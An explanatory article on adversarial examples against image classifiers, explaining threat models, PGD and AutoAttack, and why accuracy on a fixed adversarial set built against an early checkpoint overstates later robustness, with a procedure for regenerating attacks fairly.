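# Does continued training on clean data make a neural network robust to adversarial examples, and how can this be tested fairly?

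## What would it mean for clean training to bring robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. To a person, the altered image usually looks the same as the original. Nearly all image classifiers produced by ordinary training are easy to fool this way. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and train it on the results. This takes much more computation, and the finished network makes more mistakes on ordinary images, so it would matter a good deal if ordinary training alone made networks robust, given enough time. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported a late rise in resistance to attack, which they named delayed robustness. Other researchers have found that longer training leaves robustness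 unchanged or reduces it. Weighing these results requires a careful definition of "harder to fool", because one tempting test does not measure robustness.

### The attacker

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for small changes that would make it label them "ostrich". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed a picture of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after the pixel values changed by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record on GoogLeNet's scale. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint this example.

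Any claim that a network resists adversarial examples needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute with them. A black-box attacker does not, and often builds examples against another network, hoping they will also fool the target. An adversarial example transfers if it fools a network other than the one it was built against. Researchers who test their own network have its weights, so they have no reason to assume an attacker weaker than a white-box one.

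A norm expresses the size of the attacker's change to an image as one number, and the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest size allowed. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight brightness levels, provided that the result is still a valid image.

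A robustness figure is nearly meaningless without its norm and budget, because budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 covers an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. That is more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. As Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) point out in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, an $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change but not how it is distributed. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 4 lets an attacker change every value by a third of a brightness level, or turn four values from black to full brightness.

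Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can affect a network's output. The model's output is the weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its $n$ inputs. If an attacker shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Images have thousands of inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

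### From the loss to the attack

A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$ for class $k$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss for an image whose true class is $y$ is $-\log p_y$. This loss is about 0.01 when the network gives the true class a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 when that probability is 1%.

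Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the weights in many small steps. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Whether longer training brings robustness is a question about how later checkpoints in a run differ from earlier ones.

An attack turns this procedure round, holding the weights fixed and changing the image so as to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did it in a single step of size $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that this one-step method was meant to be fast and does not look for the smallest change that works. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard attack. It repeats the update

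$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the true class, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ brings the result back to the nearest permitted image. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and an attacker who respects the image format also clips it to the range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10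 during training and 20 in their hardest test; the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) uses 100 by default. The gradient depends on $\theta$, so the same image yields a different adversarial example at each checkpoint.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. AutoAttack gives the lower figure every time, in one case 42.2% against 46.5%. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10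 model at 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack. Verifiers, which are programs that prove for a given image that no change within the budget alters the answer, provide a lower bound. The share of images with such a proof, called the certified accuracy, can never exceed the AutoAttack figure, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, and the true value lies between the two.

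### Three questions about a later checkpoint

Suppose someone trains a network on ordinary images and saves one checkpoint after 20 epochs and another after 2,000. There are at least three ways to ask whether the extra training made the network harder to fool.

1. Does the later checkpoint resist adversarial examples built against the earlier one?
2. Does the later checkpoint resist adversarial examples built against itself, with the same budget?
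3. Has the minimum adversarial distance grown, that is, the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify a given image?

Resistance to old adversarial examples shows only that they transfer poorly to the network being tested, and a network can resist many of them with almost no robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one in the ordinary way and one with adversarial training. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the examples built against it but only 40.9% of those built against the other network. A test using only the other network's examples would have put its robust accuracy at 59%, when the true figure was at most 11%. Szegedy and colleagues found a wider gap with two ordinary networks of different sizes. The larger one misclassified 6.6% of the images built to fool the smaller one and 100% of those built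 to fool itself.

The same thing happens to networks that do have some robustness. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, changing only which network they used to build the examples. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 86.0% on examples built on a copy trained on ordinary images, 64.2% on examples built on an independently trained copy of itself, and 50.0% on examples built on the network itself. So a change in the weights can make old examples fail even if the new weights are no more robust. But an old example that still fools the later checkpoint proves that the checkpoint is not robust on that image, because the example lies within the budget.

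Humayun and colleagues avoided the problem of transfer by rebuilding their PGD examples against the current network after each training update. Accuracy on such examples does bear on robustness, as does the minimum adversarial distance, and the two are directly related. Write $d(x)$ for the minimum distance of an image $x$, and set it to zero if the network already misclassifies the unaltered image. The true robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is then the share of test images with $d(x) > \epsilon$, which never rises as the budget grows. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports accuracy at five budgets for an adversarially trained vision transformer. Accuracy falls from 68.31% on unaltered images to 52.46% at the smallest budget and 7.79% at the largest.

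A test at one budget measures only one point on that curve. If every image lies 1/255 from an error and further training doubles the distance to 2/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 stays at zero even though the network has improved. The average distance can instead exaggerate improvement, because a few images that move very far from any error can raise it while most stay where they were. The average distance also needs to be considered alongside ordinary accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained with extreme weight decay (a penalty on large weights) took more than twice as much distortion to fool as their better networks, but it misread 20% of unaltered test digits, compared with under 2% for those networks.

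Distance is also hard to compute. Szegedy and colleagues defined it as the smallest $\|r\|_2$ for which $x + r$ is still a valid image and the network assigns it a chosen wrong label, but they could only approximate it. A search that stops early returns too large a distance, which makes the network look more robust than it is. A weak attack has the same effect because it returns too high a robust accuracy.

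### Clean and adversarial training

Clean training, also called standard training, uses unaltered data and the ordinary loss. It looks for weights that minimise the average of $L(\theta, x, y)$ over the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the average of

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

the loss at the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image. In practice PGD stands in for the maximum, and the training procedure rebuilds the examples against the current weights as it goes along. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a simpler version, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and on one-step adversarial ones. It cut their network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. (Even that figure was flattering: examples borrowed from the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time.)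 Random changes were no substitute. When they trained on images with random noise of the same size, the error stayed at 86% to 90%.

The clean objective contains no $\delta$, so two networks with the same loss on the training images score the same on it, even if one of them fails on a slightly perturbed version of every image. Any robustness that clean training brings must therefore be a by-product of something else in the process. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that deep networks, unlike shallow linear models, can at least represent functions that resist small changes to the input, which leaves open whether ordinary training ever finds them. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks trained only on natural images were modestly more robust to one-step attacks, most clearly at small budgets. However, one-step attacks are weak, and this result concerns network size rather than training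 time.

Results about extra epochs of adversarial training don't carry over to clean training either. Too many epochs of adversarial training can reduce robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which robust test accuracy jumps after the learning rate is cut at epoch 100, then declines as adversarial training continues.

### Where networks stand now

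Networks trained without adversarial training start with almost no robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for two undefended networks on 1,024 images from FaceScrub, a set of face photographs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for clean-trained networks at a small $\ell_2$ budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the AutoAttack scores of every adversarially trained model in RobustBench.

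| Training | Data and budget | Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | FaceScrub, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | ResNet-18, ResNet-152 | 95.0–95.8% | 0% | *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* |
| Clean | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | ResNet-50, VGG-16, Wide ResNet-50-4 | 82.5–91.2% | 0.02–1.67% | *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* |
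| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | mean of 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | Bunzel |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | most robust | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| Adversarial | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | mean of 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | Bunzel |
| Adversarial | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | most robust | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |

Clean-trained networks were also vulnerable to the $\ell_1$ attacks of Shirian and colleagues. Their strongest attack on a clean-trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 96% of the images it had classified correctly, and their attacks on a clean-trained ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded on 86% to 90%.

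Progress in adversarial training has been slow and resource-intensive. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy in 2017, tested against PGD alone. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists AutoAttack scores of about 53% to 57% for methods from 2020 and reports 70.69% for its own method, using 50 million generated images. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel puts the average loss, compared with clean-trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, at 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

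If continued training on clean data raised a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from near zero to 50%, the network would come close to the average of 98 models built for robustness, without having seen an adversarial example. This would be a remarkable discovery if it were real, which is reason enough to check the attack before crediting the training.

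## Why can scores on a fixed adversarial set rise without a gain in robustness?

The way to track robustness during training that uses the least compute is to build a fixed adversarial set once, against one checkpoint, and test every later checkpoint on it. The source checkpoint is the one the attacker used to build the examples, and the target checkpoint is the one being tested. The set tends to get easier as training continues, even if the network becomes no more robust, because it contains inputs that the source checkpoint's weights get wrong, and training changes those weights.

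### An example with four weights

Suppose a linear classifier with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) multiplies each of four input values by its weight, adds the products and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. For the input (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0), the correct answer is "positive". The total is 0.3, so the classifier is right.

An attacker may change each input value by up to 0.1. All four weights are positive, so the attacker does the most damage by lowering every value by 0.1. The altered input is (0, 0, 0, −0.1). Its score is −0.1, so the classifier gets it wrong. This altered input becomes the fixed set.

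Further training changes the weights to (1, 1, 1, −1). The unaltered input still scores 0.3, because its fourth value is zero. The old adversarial example now scores (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1, which is correct, so accuracy on the fixed set rises from 0% to 100%. But an attacker who looks at the new weights will raise the fourth input instead of lowering it. That gives (0, 0, 0, 0.1), which scores −0.1, the same wrong score the old example received before the further training.

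The minimum adversarial distance is the same for both classifiers, so robustness has not improved. A change of up to $\epsilon$ per input can lower the score by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 4 for both classifiers, so the smallest change that brings the score to zero is 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 per input. If training instead moves the last weight to −2, the old example looks even safer, but the minimum distance shrinks to 0.3 / 5 = 0.06.

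| Weights | Score, unaltered input | Score, old adversarial example | Score, regenerated example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.075 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.075 |
| (1, 1, 1, −2) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.06 |

The example extends to any number of inputs. Suppose there are $n$ weights, each 1 or −1, and training reverses the sign of $k$ of them. A fresh attack still lowers the score by $\epsilon n$, but the old perturbation lowers it by only $\epsilon(n - 2k)$, because it now moves $k$ inputs in the wrong direction. When half the signs have changed, the old perturbation has no effect on the score. Deep networks are not linear, but PGD also uses gradient signs that depend on the weights, so its old perturbations can become less effective for the same reason when the weights change.

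### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call the general effect regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result on one noisy measurement will usually give a less extreme result on the next.

The measurement here is the logit margin, the network's raw score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means a wrong answer. An altered image is hard partly because of the image itself, which affects every network trained on similar data, and partly because of the network's weights at that moment. A set of one checkpoint's failures will therefore include many inputs on which those particular weights do unusually badly, and different weights will do better on some of them.

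Suppose that, over a large collection of altered images, the margins at two checkpoints have the same average of 2, the same spread, and a correlation of 0.6. The best linear prediction of an image's later margin from its earlier margin $m$ is then $2 + 0.6(m - 2)$. An image with an earlier margin of −1 has a predicted later margin of 0.2, which is just high enough for a correct classification. If the two distributions are identical, the number of images that are newly misclassified equals the number that are newly classified correctly. A test set made only of the earlier failures includes the images that recovered but leaves out all the new failures.

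Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), measured transfer on sets filtered in this way, counting only the examples that had fooled the source network. On such a set the source scores 0% by definition, so any change in the score has to be a rise. Keeping every attacked image, including those on which the attack failed, removes this filter but leaves a subtler selection in place. The attack itself searches all the permitted changes for the one that does most damage to the source. Write $m_t$ for the margin at checkpoint $t$ and $\delta_0$ for the old perturbation. Then for every checkpoint

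$$\min_{\delta \in S} m_t(x + \delta) \le m_t(x + \delta_0).$$

The left side is the margin under the worst permitted change, and the right side is the margin on the fixed example. If the attack is perfect, the two are equal at the source checkpoint. At later checkpoints, the fixed example can be easier than the worst case but never harder, so any error overstates the later network's robustness.

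Attacking the source model more thoroughly does not solve this problem. Kurakin and colleagues found that, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, examples from a one-step attack transferred best and those from one of their iterative attacks transferred worst. This is probably because repeated steps fit the perturbation more closely to the source model's weights. If so, attacking the first checkpoint more carefully may produce a fixed set on which later checkpoints score higher.

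### Old attacks on a finished network

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, measured how quickly adversarial examples lose their effect as a network trains. They wanted to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires, and suspected that the examples it generates in the early epochs contribute little. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, then used the weights from earlier epochs to generate adversarial versions of the test images, with 10 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested the finished network on each set of images.

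The finished network classified examples from the earliest epochs about as accurately as unaltered images. Its accuracy fell as the examples came from later epochs, down to its accuracy under an attack on its own final weights. The drops were sharp where the learning rate (the size of each weight update) was reduced. In a 155-epoch run of the same architecture, accuracy was 75.2% on unaltered images and 41.0% under an attack on the final weights. A larger network, a WideResNet-28x10, showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 86.8% and 48.5%.

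Every point on the curve tests the same network, with the same robustness, so the gap of about 34 percentage points comes entirely from the choice of source. An experimenter who built a set in the first few epochs and kept it would have measured about 75% robust accuracy for the finished ResNet-50, but its accuracy was only 41% when the attack used its own weights.

These networks were adversarially trained, so the curve can't show how fast examples would go out of date during clean training. The networks had gained robustness, and they had trained on adversarial versions of the training images from the same early epochs, which may have helped them with the early test examples. But Gupta and colleagues also trained networks on clean images for the first 55 to 120 epochs before switching to adversarial ones. Robust accuracy stayed at almost 0% until the switch, so any substantial rise on a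 fixed set during that phase would have been an artefact.

Adversarial examples built a few epochs earlier can still work very well. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and built examples on the network from each of the three epochs before the last. They compared the errors and loss these examples caused on the final network with those on the network they were built on. The ratios were all above 0.93, higher than for examples built on networks trained from other random seeds. They also warn that weights change drastically early in training, so perturbations from that stage are nearly useless later.

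Together, the two studies suggest that the score on a fixed adversarial set depends on how far the weights have moved since the examples were built, rather than on the number of epochs as such. As the set slowly goes out of date, the score climbs with further training. A real delayed gain in robustness would also make the score climb, so the two are hard to tell apart.

### Sources from clean training

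Researchers who study attacks on unseen networks have tested many checkpoints from clean training runs to find which makes the best source of adversarial examples. Their results show how much the score on a fixed set depends on when in training the experimenter builds it. The results can't show how quickly a fixed set becomes less effective against later checkpoints of the same run, because the targets were separately trained networks.

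*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) trained a ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 150 epochs and attacked it at every epoch with a budget of 4/255. It tested the resulting adversarial examples on ten fully trained networks of various architectures, using only images that all ten classified correctly when unaltered. Examples made from the final epoch fooled these networks 56.06% of the time, while examples from epoch 54, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, fooled them 70.16% of the time. The same ten networks therefore had an average accuracy of about 44% on the final-epoch examples and 30% on those from epoch 54. On ImageNet the fooling rates were closer, at 19.97% and 17.81%.

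Earlier researchers explained this by supposing that networks first learn robust features, which still predict the class after a small adversarial change, and learn brittle ones later. If so, longer clean training should make a network easier to fool. Gubri and colleagues tested the idea with two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly brittle ones. Under this explanation, adversarial examples from a source trained on brittle features should transfer better as training goes on, while those from a source trained on robust features should transfer worse. Instead, transfer from both sources peaked at around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined.

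They connect the decline with sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Sharpness dropped when the learning rate did, just as transfer peaked, and then slowly increased. Training methods that keep sharpness low produced sources whose examples transferred much better, and those from the best source fooled the CIFAR-10 targets about 86% of the time. This is good evidence that transfer can fall for reasons other than a shift from robust to brittle features. We can infer little about the source's own robustness, because Gubri and colleagues measured how well its examples fooled other networks, not how large a change it took to fool the source.

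Adversarial examples are much harder to resist when they are built from many checkpoints at once. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 run and averaged their gradients at each attack step. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the resulting examples fooled four other networks 99.9% of the time on average, compared with 91.7% for examples built on four different architectures. On ImageNet, however, adding the checkpoints with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign of overfitting, reduced the success rate.

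Changing a network's weights doesn't always protect it from old adversarial examples. It gave little protection in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where the attacker had twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and searched for perturbations that worked on many checkpoints. An ordinary fixed set is built against one checkpoint with a modest budget, so its examples are much more likely to fail once the weights change.

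### A network from another seed

An experimenter can train one more network to estimate how easily a different network classifies a particular adversarial set correctly. Suppose the set comes from the checkpoint at epoch 20 of a clean run, and the checkpoint at epoch 2,000 classifies 60% of it correctly. The control is a second network trained for 20 epochs with the same architecture and data but a different random seed, which gives it different initial weights. If it also scores about 60%, the improvement cannot be credited to the extra 1,980 epochs. The set should be made only from images that all the networks classify correctly when unaltered, as in the CIFAR-10 tests of Gubri and colleagues, so that differences in ordinary accuracy don't affect the comparison.

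Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, ran what amounts to this control on a large scale. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and built 100,000 adversarial examples that fooled it, 100 for each of 1,000 test images. They then trained 100 more networks that differed from the first only in their initial weights. On average, these networks resisted 92% of the examples. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with the standard VGG-19 architecture and 10,000 examples that had fooled the original network, the new networks resisted 64% on average.

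Those figures are probably higher than PGD examples would give. Katzir and Elovici used an attack that moves along the source's decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, and leaves its examples very close to it. A slight shift of the boundary is enough to make them fail. PGD usually pushes examples further past the boundary, as far as the budget allows.

Adversarially trained networks show the same effect under PGD. Gupta and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28x10 trained first on clean images and then on adversarial ones. It scored 49.7% on examples built against it and 65.7% on examples built against an independent copy trained in the same way. Mądry and colleagues found a similar gap with a copy of their own network. In both studies, the network and its copy had trained for the same length of time.

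The control is imperfect because a network from another seed usually differs more from the source than the next few checkpoints of the same run do, as Zheng and colleagues found. It may therefore classify more of the set correctly than a checkpoint with a little extra training would. A long-trained checkpoint could score below the control and still have become somewhat more robust. It could also score above the control only because it has moved further from the source in whatever respect the old examples exploit. Results can also depend on the seed, which is a reason to use several control seeds. Katzir and Elovici built matching examples against two CIFAR-10 sources that differed only in their seeds. When they left out the examples that fooled no target, the two sources gave the same result in only 27% of cases. The control can expose a false improvement, but showing that robustness has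 improved requires a regenerated attack.

### Datasets filtered against one model

The same bias can arise without any perturbation. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. That ResNet-50 scores close to zero by construction, so another network's higher score reflects both better recognition and regression to the mean. If longer training raised the original ResNet-50's score, the rise would be just as ambiguous.

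The remedy is again to test a ResNet-50 trained from another seed. If most of the photographs are inherently hard, for example because the object is in an unusual position, the new copy will also fail on most of them, and a large gain by another network will be informative. If the copy classifies a good share of the set correctly, that share is the baseline for other networks. Comparing two networks that weren't used for filtering is fairer than comparing either with the filter model. Even then, a network that closely resembles the filter model will be at some disadvantage because it shares more of that model's unusual mistakes.

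Privacy tools provide a related case in which people altered their pictures once and the networks kept changing. Fawkes and LowKey add small perturbations to photographs before users post them online. They aim to make a facial recognition system that learns from these photographs fail to recognise the same person in an unaltered picture. The tools compute the perturbations as adversarial examples against known recognition models and rely on them transferring to other models.

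Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, found that newer models defeated both tools within a year. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and didn't work against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021 and didn't work against a recognition model based on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month. Nobody had trained these models to resist the tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think the tools failed because their makers designed the perturbations to defeat the recognition systems of the time, and had no reason to expect them to work on later ones. They don't conclude that the newer models are robust in general.

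### An attacker with an old copy

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that it matters whether the attacker or the developer acts first. People who post altered photographs must act first, and the developer can respond with a better model. With ordinary adversarial examples, the developer acts first by deploying a network, and the attacker adapts to it. Testing a late checkpoint on an old adversarial set reverses this order, so it is the wrong test of robustness against a white-box attacker.

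An adversarial set built on an old version of a network measures resistance to one realistic threat. If a company's network leaks, the company may replace it with a new version. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) considers an attacker who has the weights of every earlier version but not those of the current one. A network that has trained further might well score high on a set built this way, and its developer could have good reason to care about the result, even if an attacker with the new weights could fool the network on every image.

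Running PGD once against one old checkpoint is a lenient test, even of resistance to old-copy attacks. The attacker can combine several old versions, much as Li and colleagues combined checkpoints, and can choose an attack designed to transfer. In the ImageNet tests of Gubri and colleagues, randomly resizing the image during the attack raised the success rate of attacks made on a fully trained source model from 17.8% to 47.0% at the same budget. The 2026 review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* cites more than a dozen papers on improving transfer. A developer who claims resistance to old-copy attacks should therefore test against several of these methods and specify which versions the attacker holds. The claim also holds only while the new weights stay secret.

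## How should attacks be regenerated at each checkpoint?

Even a regenerated attack can give a misleading result. If it gets worse at finding adversarial examples on later checkpoints, the score can rise without the network becoming more robust. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give widely used advice on avoiding such mistakes, and urge people who propose defences to try as hard as they can to break their own work. Most of the advice also applies to a series of checkpoints, provided that each is attacked with the same effort.

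### The procedure

1. Save checkpoints at log-spaced times, so that each comes a fixed multiple later than the one before. With 20 checkpoints between epochs 1 and 2,000, the multiple is about 1.5, and eight of them fall within the first 20 epochs. Saving one every 100 epochs would miss this early period altogether.
2. Freeze the weights of each checkpoint and put the network in test mode, which switches off any randomness used only in training.
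3. Choose a set of held-out images, which the network never trains on, and use the same images at every checkpoint.
4. Attack each image afresh, with the same norm, budget, number of steps and number of restarts at every checkpoint.
5. Record the outcome for each image: whether the checkpoint classified the unaltered image correctly, whether the attack fooled it, and the most damaging altered image that the attack found, even if the attack failed.
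6. Repeat the attack on some of the images with twice as many steps. If the score falls at any checkpoint, increase the effort at all of them.
7. Test each checkpoint on the examples built against every other checkpoint.

Recording outcomes per image makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose two checkpoints each classify about half of 1,000 attacked images correctly, and the later one scores 2 percentage points higher. If each checkpoint was tested on different images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so the gain could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same images, and 30 became resistant while 10 became vulnerable, the gain is still 2 points but its standard error is only about 0.6 points.

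Saving the altered images also allows an independent check on the attack code. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe a bug in the first version of their attack. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after $k$ stages the total change could be $k$ times the permitted 8/255. They now save the final images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original network and data. The same bug could easily occur in a study of checkpoints if the experimenter starts each attack from the previous checkpoint's adversarial example.

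### Step size, steps and restarts

The right step size for PGD depends on the budget $\epsilon$. A pixel's random starting value can be at one end of the permitted range when the best value is at the other, $2\epsilon$ away, and an attack with too few small steps cannot reach it. If the steps are too large, pixel values jump between the ends of the range and the attack cannot converge. A step of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 but four times a budget of 0.5/255, so an experimenter who tests several budgets should adjust the step size for each.

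Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried fixed step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$ on 43 networks built to be robust. A step size of $\epsilon/4$ with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. They also designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress after 22% of the steps, then at shorter and shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy across the 43 networks was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best fixed-step version. The difference is small, but with APGD the experimenter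 also doesn't have to choose a step size for each checkpoint.

Carlini and colleagues advise choosing the number of steps by plotting the attack's success against it until the curve levels off, then checking that doubling the steps does not increase success. They say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one study needed a million. They see little point in testing against an attacker who can compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

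Passing the doubling test doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst change. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few steps, at a lower loss than APGD reaches. Doubling the steps can therefore reveal that an attack stopped too early, but not that it is stuck. The experimenter should also repeat the test at every checkpoint, because an attack that had enough steps at epoch 20 may need more at epoch 2,000.

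A restart runs the attack again from another random point within the budget. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right after every restart, so a checkpoint given ten restarts will tend to look weaker than one given five. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have proved effective, but they don't insist on this for every run. An experimenter could try ten restarts on a small sample of images at several checkpoints, then use five for the full test if the extra five cause almost no additional errors.

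The choice of software library can greatly change an attack's measured strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks and gave each attack the same number of passes through the network. It scored each attack by how close it came, across all perturbation budgets, to the best result found by any of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Many libraries also return the result of an attack's last step, while AttackBench keeps the best result from any step. Changing libraries partway through a series of checkpoints could therefore make a network appear much more robust.

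### AutoAttack

Different attacks fail on different images, so running several is more reliable than running one for longer. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all the attacks' settings in advance.

| Part | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | raises the loss until the network gives any wrong answer | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, using the DLR loss, which avoids a numerical failure of cross-entropy | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
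| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, without gradients | 5,000 tries |

On CIFAR-10, the nine targets are every class except the correct one. On ImageNet, they are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image.

AutoAttack counts an attack on an image as successful if any of its four parts fools the network. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, FAB did not reduce accuracy below its clean level of 79.28%. The two versions of APGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%, because other parts succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally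 reported for all but one. For 13 networks, it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

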